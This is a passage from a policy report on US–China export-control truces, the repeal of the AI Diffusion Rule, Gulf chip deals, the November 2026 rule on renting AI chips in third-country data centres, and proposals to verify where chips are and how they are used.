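BIS did not mention the agreement with China in the notice or set any condition for China to meet. It promised only to keep evaluating American interests during the year. The governments therefore linked the two suspensions in their public statements, but the American regulation does not. If China had resumed its October controls in the spring of 2026, the Affiliates Rule would have stayed suspended until BIS decided otherwise.

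The notice gave the end date as 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension." Squire Patton Boggs took these words as a sign that the rule might continue to be used in negotiations.

### From one year to two months

On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. He had just met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things," as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Beijing confirmed the extension five days later and said it would give both sides room to evaluate how they were carrying out their commitments, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

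The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the summit also produced a working group on agriculture and a plan to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way. Neither government announced any change to the chip controls.

BIS took six weeks to put its part of the extension into law. In the meantime, the National Law Review (2026) warned exporters that the government had not explicitly confirmed that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. Companies had to prepare to resume checking their customers' owners on 10 November, in case the rule returned.

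BIS issued the extension on 5 November and published it in the Federal Register on 9 November, the last day of the old suspension, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The agency did not change the rule and left the public comments on it for later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the new date.

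On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October controls, the company lists and the port fees (聯合新聞網, *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*). It left the decision on the mineral ban for later in the month because that suspension had 17 more days to run. This gap let Beijing see what Washington did next before deciding on the minerals, whether or not MOFCOM planned it.

### The companies that BIS did not list

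At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the Commerce Department had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker ChangXin. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was trying not to escalate tensions with Beijing. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already listed.

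The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* describes a "tacit understanding" in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Such an understanding made sense because BIS could have recreated much of the Affiliates Rule by adding subsidiaries to the Entity List one at a time. Without some restraint on new listings, the rule's suspension would have been of little use to China.

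But neither government has published such a promise, and other American agencies showed less restraint. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its own list of Chinese military companies in June. The available evidence suggests that Washington more likely held back by choice, to protect the truce, than because it had agreed to do so with Beijing.

A government that has never admitted to holding back can stop without visibly breaking its word. It also gets little credit for its restraint, because Beijing cannot count the companies that BIS decided not to list.

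### New measures during the truce

The truce did not stop either side from adding restrictions elsewhere. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on a possible loophole that let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. MOFCOM's spokesperson urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), but announced no countermeasure.

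Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* lists the steps China took in August, including strict case-by-case review of exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and bans on dealing with seven organisations. MOFCOM also opened its first national security investigation into imports, which covered printers and copiers. The state-run newspaper presented the measures as a response to American restrictions on goods from cotton to chips.

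Both governments kept the rules suspended while they retaliated in other ways. MOFCOM could have reinstated the October controls in August, but it chose new measures that harmed fewer companies. The two sides seem to have treated the suspensions as a limit on how far they would retaliate.

### A chip rule on the day of the summit

BIS published an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension and, a week later, announced a new rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

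American politics partly explains the timing. The Republicans had lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some of Nvidia's sales.

MOFCOM responded on 17 November with a statement accusing the United States of departing from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the same statement, it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and asked for a return to consultation.

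Two days later the presidents hardly mentioned chips in public. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting included them. Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage differences they could not yet resolve. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

China's mineral ban would have returned on 28 November if MOFCOM had done nothing. As The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out, Beijing could have retaliated by letting this happen, without announcing any new restriction. On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a promise from a summit in May.

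Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous day with Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. There is no evidence that Beijing extended the suspension because of his return, and Beijing had probably planned to bring the mineral deadline closer to the others anyway.

### Why Beijing waited

Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told reporters that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was showing some patience while the US government decided what it wanted, though China still had many options. On this reading, one part of a divided administration issued the chip rule, and Chinese retaliation might have strengthened the officials who wanted to go further.

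Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, made a similar point in a syndicated article that NDTV carried, calling Trump "Xi's best option." Xi also has reason to want calm abroad because the Communist Party will hold a leadership congress in 2027.

Beijing did not yet know how much the rule would hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that had opposed H20 sales, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. China would therefore lose a large amount of computing power if BIS enforced the rule strictly. But data centres that already served Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. That period ends in mid-February 2027, after all the current suspensions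 expire.

The mineral extension is good evidence that Beijing valued the truce more than immediate retaliation. It is weaker evidence that the truce can survive a major new chip control, because China committed to only two months and had not yet felt the rule's full effect.

The MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, might provoke a stronger reaction. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that it was probably "a pretty big red line" for China.

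### On the way to Miami

On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. MOFCOM asked for dialogue and reserved the right to take "necessary measures." On 1 December it complained about American actions since Busan, including the chip rule, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and more than 20 measures by the telecoms regulator, the FCC (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*).

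China also announced new export controls at the end of November. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain walking robots, their main parts and related software. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, published on a German investment site, relays a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products will follow. The article does not connect the robot controls with the chip rule. They may be a quiet response to it, but China is also a leading maker of such robots and may simply want to keep the technology in the country.

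Both governments were still preparing for their presidents to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*. The two countries had agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," but by early December the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods were still not final, and neither side had announced a further extension of the truce.

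### Two versions of one understanding

In November both governments appealed to an understanding that has no joint text. MOFCOM said that the chip rule went against it. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that China had understood there would be some tariffs and that the proposed 20% rate "falls within that understanding," as The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs* reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which government was right, and officials have no text to cite when they disagree.

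A published text would not have settled everything, since the Geneva talks produced a joint statement and within weeks the two governments were arguing over whether China's promise covered rare earth licences. A short list of measures that both sides agreed not to take would have been more useful, but Washington would have found it hard to sign because it would have had to promise China not to tighten the chip controls.

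The dispute over rare earth deliveries has the same cause. American officials have repeatedly complained that fewer Chinese magnets are arriving than expected, and Bessent pressed He Lifeng on this in a call on 6 November. 聯合新聞網 cites an unnamed think tank's estimate that China's rare earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan, but it does not explain the calculation, so the figure may be unreliable.

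China can honour every suspension in the table and still export fewer magnets. The suspensions cover the October 2025 controls, but licences for dysprosium, terbium and other magnet metals fall under the April 2025 rule, which stayed in force. Neither government has published a quantity or a deadline for approving licences. The soybean promise is easier to check because it includes a number. Bessent acknowledged in September that China was keeping that promise, but said it was falling short on other farm goods.

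### Two presidents

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to CNA. They had met three times in 2026, and the meetings helped produce the extension to January. But because the arrangement depends on the two men, it weakens when one of them loses authority at home. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that, after the midterm elections, Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised.

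Trump's officials suspended the Affiliates Rule by an ordinary BIS notice, and they can extend the suspension the same way. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, Trump could not suspend it by notice unless the Act allowed him to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the US and China to become more competitive once the new Congress met in January, and China to fall back on its rare earth controls.

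The two governments have begun to build a channel for talks below the presidential level. A joint Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its reported work covers tariffs and farm goods, and there is no sign that it could hear complaints about export controls.

### Short suspensions

One view is that the short deadlines preserve pressure. Each government keeps a finished rule ready, and the other knows the date the rule will return. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China had only extended the suspension of its restrictions aimed at the United States and had not dismantled its export controls. Pillsbury called the original exchange a "conditional pause, not a full rollback." A government that thinks the other is not delivering can shorten the next extension, as Washington may have done when it agreed to two months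 in September.

The other view is that the deadlines preserve peace, because they force officials to meet and give each side something to lose by walking away. Lee described the message of the Shenzhen summit as "Let's just keep talking." Renewal also requires each government to make a small public gesture towards the other, even in a bad month such as November 2026.

The record so far favours this second view for relations between the governments, which kept renewing their suspensions through disputes over drones, chips and tariffs. But the short deadlines make the relief much less useful to companies. Dechert advised exporters to stay ready for the Affiliates Rule's return, so they bear some of its cost even while it is suspended. An American magnet buyer with two months of assurance has the same reason to look for other suppliers as South Korean chipmakers had after 2019.

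In Osgood's scheme, each successful exchange leads to a larger one. In the US–China truce, the first suspension lasted a year and the second two months, and neither government offered to relax another export control when it renewed. Unless they agree on another extension in Miami or soon after, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls will return after 10 January. Beijing would then have 17 days to decide whether to let the mineral ban return as well.

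## Rules for data centres in third countries

The United States has twice written rules for third countries, where Chinese companies can rent American chips that they may not import. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy, with exemptions for trusted governments and companies, but BIS never enforced it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia then negotiated their own supplies of chips. A second rule, issued in November 2026, requires a licence for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

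### A worldwide requirement with graded exemptions

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS wanted a rule this broad because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. How much the rule affected a country depended on the exemptions.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced no cap. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed cut off. All other countries fell into a middle group with limits set in TPP, which convert into chips as follows:

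| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit | In H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | About 50,000 |
| Whole country, if its government signed an agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million TPP | About 100,000 |
| One company placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, pointed out that a buyer could abuse this exemption by setting up several shell companies. They suggested lowering the exemption limit to about 300 chips, then doubling it every year for three years.

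Data centre operators could also apply for approved status. "Universal" status was open to companies from the United States and its close allies, and let them build in most of the world under a single authorisation. These companies could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power in the middle group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep most of their computing power in the United States. An American operator with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than Poland's national cap.

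"National" status was for other operators outside the embargoed countries, and covered particular sites. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sold to an ordinary company under a licence counted against the host country's cap. Once the company gained national status, its chips counted against its own allowance instead. In return, approved operators had to meet strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers.

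### Why partners objected

India and Israel complained that they were not among the favoured allies. India was likely to reach its cap quickly because of its size. The rule also put Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of eastern Europe in the middle group, so it treated members of the European Union differently from one another.

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement, but the rule did not mention any way to join the favoured group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, thought BIS should say openly that joining was possible. That would give governments a larger reward for cooperating and weaken the impression that the United States meant to shut out poorer countries for good.

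On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. As a result, nobody found out how many governments would have signed an agreement to get more chips.

The decision left some governments with much more reason to bargain than others. Singaporean companies could again buy advanced chips without a licence, so Singapore had nothing to ask for. The Gulf states had needed licences since 2023, when BIS extended its controls to much of the Middle East.

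### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and the United States agreed a framework for AI cooperation during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plans, had already given up its Chinese investments before Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024.

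Saudi Arabia's main public promise was to invest in the United States. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, he raised an earlier pledge of $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, though this covered the whole economy. During the visit, the Saudi state-backed company Humain received approval to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. The Commerce Department approved the same number for G42 and required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

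If the approved chips are B300s, with a TPP of about 54,000 each, 35,000 of them total 1.89 billion TPP. That is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Saudi Arabia over three years, even with the doubled cap. Humain might have obtained its own allowance under the old rule, but only by meeting published security standards. Under the new approach, officials negotiated the terms with each buyer.

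Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than the companies plan to install. Shortly before the end of 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first delivery of Nvidia's latest chips, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. By then Humain was talking about installing up to 600,000 chips within three years. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that Humain said in late August 2026 that a system using AMD chips was running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) adds that Humain's cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems had also opened.

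Humain's next order is also small compared with its targets. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a plan for about 27,000 chips, with installation of the first 6,000 starting in the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000 are next-generation Nvidia chips that would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Most of those would serve an unnamed American customer.

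Less information is public about deliveries to the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips there and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are also developing Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, but the number of chips installed there is not public.

In July 2026 BIS made access for the UAE partly permanent. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists them as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, and the Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 lasts only 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026), unless BIS acts first. To keep their status, the two companies must become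 "U.S. companies" or apply for approval through BIS's advisory opinion process.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS justified looser chip controls for the UAE by citing Emirati help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, as well as trade and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. BIS also mentioned the UAE's commitment to preventing the misuse of American technology. The UAE therefore earned looser controls by its conduct, though much of that conduct was unrelated to chips.

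Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned that officials would struggle to negotiate this way with dozens of countries at once. Biden's officials took months to help arrange the deal between Microsoft and G42, and they never reached a wider agreement with the UAE. The Gulf deals do not disprove the warning, since these two buyers were unusually rich and had the president's attention.

### The rule of November 2026

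The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the National Law Review (2026), it removed the country groups, the caps, the exception for small orders and approved status for data centres. Much of this relief was needed only under a worldwide licence requirement. But licences are now required again for Malaysia, and a trusted operator there can no longer apply for the status designed for data centres. The older, general scheme for validated end users remains.

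The repeal came with two new licence requirements. The first applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covers nearly all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them.

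BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The law firm therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

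The rule makes chip sellers responsible for knowing who rents the chips. They must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese customers. If the operator starts renting Chinese companies more compute than permitted on chips it already owns, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same place.

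Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also wants sellers to look at customers from other countries who train AI models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

### Working out the threshold

Suppose that a Japanese operator has 3,000 H200s in Osaka and 2,000 in Fukuoka. It rents 500 of the Osaka chips and 300 of the Fukuoka chips to Chinese companies. (The operator and its figures are invented.) Only the chips that serve those companies count:

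- Osaka: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP
- Fukuoka: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP
- Together: 12,665,600 TPP

Each site is below 12 million on its own, so the operator does not need a licence under this test if it runs them separately. But BIS adds them together if they are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. A digital connection can be enough to link them. The combined total would put the operator over the threshold, and Nvidia would need a licence to send more chips to either site for this service.

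The operator could get back under the threshold by taking 43 chips from its Chinese customers, which would leave them with 757 chips and a combined TPP of 11,984,824. It could also stop pooling the two sites. If the sites were in Malaysia, the operator would need a licence for new H200s even without any Chinese customers, unless it had an American parent company.

Newer chips use up the allowance faster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 223 B300s are enough to exceed 12 million TPP. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the number of chips that fit under it will keep falling as chips improve.

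Even so, 757 H200s could train a model like V3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's main model of late 2024, in roughly five months. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time to train V3, and an H800 calculates about as fast as an H200. A Chinese company might also rent from several unconnected operators, though it is hard to train one model across sites that do not work together.

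### Who the exemptions help

The threshold mainly spares small operators and ordinary cloud customers. A data centre can rent a few servers to a Chinese bank without applying for a US licence, but it must still screen its customers well enough to satisfy its supplier.

In the five named countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent do not need a licence under the country requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The exemption protects American industry and much of the investment in those countries, but gives local operators reason to feel that the rule favours foreigners. American operators still need a licence if they supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

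Another exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. A Chinese retailer could use one to choose which shoes to show a shopper, but not to write an advertisement, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS.

The scope of this exemption could matter to the operator in Osaka and Fukuoka. Suppose that 200 of the 800 chips it rents to Chinese customers run only recommendation systems. Holland & Knight describe the exemption as covering computing power used exclusively for such systems. On that reading, the 200 chips don't count, and the other 600 come to about 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold. WilmerHale describe it as applying when a data centre provides computing power only for such systems. On that reading, the operator might get no benefit, because its other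 Chinese customers do different work.

BIS reviews applications under both requirements case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial for chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. The governments of the five countries can improve their companies' chances by cooperating with BIS, but the rule does not specify what level of cooperation would end the licence requirement.

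Data centres with existing Chinese customers have a 90-day period, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster report that those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." An operator must receive the licence by that date, so slow processing by officials could make it miss the deadline.

Applying may also be risky, because an operator that asks for permission to continue may reveal past business that BIS considers illegal. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call several of BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable.

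Companies and governments can submit formal comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, for example to ask for a higher threshold or a clearer definition of linked sites. The rule applies in the meantime, and BIS does not have to change it.

### Reactions in the five countries

Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia, according to the bank CIMB. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of construction would reduce the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. But IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that two Malaysian companies involved in building data centres lost nearly a fifth of their market value the day after the announcement.

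The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and expected the two countries to find common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially explained them. He was also investigating claims that tenants had re-exported chips, but told Malaysiakini that he had not yet seen documents proving them (*Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*).

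On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes him as telling parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, but the permits do not show who receives the chips that stay. Washington wants Malaysia to enforce the controls better, and could help by sharing its own records.

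Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies there. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use Singapore to evade them. Many chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, and he expected to manage the loss of that trade, but he was more worried about chips for local users. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that a Singaporean minister met Kessler, the head of BIS, the day after the announcement. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access".

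Singapore had already allowed an American inspection in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a local data centre company that investigators suspected of diverting chips to China. BIS blacklisted the company in November 2026. Wong's offer is still useful, because American officials can visit Singapore more easily than China, but letting inspectors in did not protect Singapore from the new licence requirement.

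Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil seem to have said less in public during the first two weeks. None of the five governments appears to have retaliated. The exemptions probably helped, since much of the planned construction can continue. But these governments also depend on American chips, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion. Their restraint is therefore not good evidence that they consider the rule fair.

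### What China could gain

Chinese companies benefit from some of the exemptions. A Chinese social media company can keep renting chips abroad to run its recommendations, and a start-up can rent a few hundred H200s. But the exemptions apply whatever Beijing does, with no provision for raising the threshold if China relaxes its mineral controls or lowering it if China tightens them.

Case-by-case review leaves some room for a bargain, because officials could approve more Chinese customers when relations improve. But without a published condition, Beijing would not know what it had to do in return, and it might not be able to tell whether an approval was a concession or a routine decision about one data centre.

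Rented computing power would suit a cautious exchange of concessions better than delivered chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) observes that limits on remote access shift the controls from individual shipments to the use of computing power over time. A government can permit remote access for six months and then stop it, but it cannot easily recover an H200 chip delivered to Hangzhou. The concession would still not be fully reversible, because the customer would keep any model it had trained.

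Chips inside the United States would be even easier to cut off. The new control covers exports and transfers abroad, so its text does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. This seems to follow from how the rule defines a transfer, and BIS has not presented it as an offer to China.

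## Proposals for chips whose location and use can be checked

The November 2026 rule makes chip sellers responsible for knowing who uses a data centre that may be thousands of kilometres away. Some researchers want the chips to supply part of the evidence. They propose that governments allow chips to be sold more freely if they can confirm where the chips are, who uses them and for what. Engineers could soon check location cheaply, but checking use, which matters more for sales to China, is much harder.

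### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat location, user and use as separate tasks. They describe ten methods that they think officials, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year:

| Task | Method | In use already? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | In similar form | Low |
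| Location | On-site inspection | Yes | High |
| Location | Live video from fixed cameras | In similar form | Medium |
| Location | Video tour that an auditor directs | In similar form | Medium |
| Location | Recalling randomly chosen chips | No | High |
| Location | Measuring signal delay | No | High |
| User | Stricter customer checks by exporters | Yes | Medium |
| User | Audits of those checks | In similar form | Medium |
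| Use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | In similar form | Low |
| Use | Audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply | No | Medium |

The effectiveness ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not test results. "High" means that even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the method difficult to evade. Three of the six location methods are rated "high," but neither of the two methods for checking use is.

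Even an on-site inspection can fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the men set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines they had already shipped, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to read the labels and also check that the equipment works.

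Random recall would avoid the visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled them to another country would struggle to get them back in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company bought 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. Each recall has a 95% chance of picking a chip that is still there. If BIS recalls 60 chips, the chance that it misses all the smuggled ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

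The recall should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the Nvidia chips each year.

The November rule has since made some of the work on users compulsory. Exporters must keep records of a data centre's customer checks and warn the buyer that it will need permission if it starts supplying restricted customers, as the National Law Review explains.

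For use, an auditor could calculate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = chip's top speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that runs 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40% of their top 16-bit speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. That takes about a quarter of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3. The November rule limits capacity at any one time rather than total operations. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s for a year without exceeding the 12 million TPP threshold, even though it would do over eight times as much computing as the first customer.

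Neither figure shows what the customer computed. An auditor could compare the amount with the customer's declared business and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs so much. But a front company can declare a business that would explain heavy use, and some dangerous work may not need much computing power.

### How signal delay shows location

The most developed new method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It would work as follows:

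1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key, and a register records where the chip should be.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the new number shows that nobody recorded the answer in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.
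5. The verifier converts this time into a maximum distance and compares it with the register. Other landmark servers can repeat the test.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal goes there and back, so the calculation divides by two:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the register places a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip can be at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres from the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

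The chip may be much closer than 400 kilometres, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If the chip is 25 kilometres away, the signal travels for only a quarter of a millisecond, and other delays take up the rest of the 4 milliseconds. These delays make the chip seem further away than it is, never closer.

A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but the data centre's owner can delay the signal. If the round trip takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Officials would have to treat a slow or missing answer as a reason to investigate.

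Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could fool a verifier who estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one who calculates the maximum distance from the speed of light. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within 4 milliseconds must come from within 600 kilometres, since the signal travels both ways. Smugglers would do better to take over a landmark server, or to extract the chip's key and answer from a different machine.

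### Accuracy and cost

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to distinguish Johor from neighbouring Singapore, or Shenzhen from neighbouring Hong Kong. To reach this accuracy, the verifier would have to know the delays other than signal travel time to within about a third of a millisecond.

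Cost estimates vary but are all small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Both papers cite the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne. Even the highest yearly figure is about 0.5% of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026.

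The method works only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it cannot reveal a theft from a warehouse or during shipping. It also doesn't identify who is renting the chip, so chips in Johor would pass every location test even if a Chinese company were training a model on them.

### Chips that measure or limit their own use

Other designs would make the chip record what it does, or stop it from doing certain things. Ansari reviews 20 ways to control AI compute through hardware and rates how ready each is. The main examples are:

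| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power meters, site inspections |
| Possible soon with more engineering | Location by signal delay, registers of chips |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters in the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

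Signal delay is further along than most of the new methods because developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. The H100 also has some of the features that the more ambitious designs need. It contains a key that Nvidia sets during manufacture, accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed, and has counters that track its operations. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers and find faults, not to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

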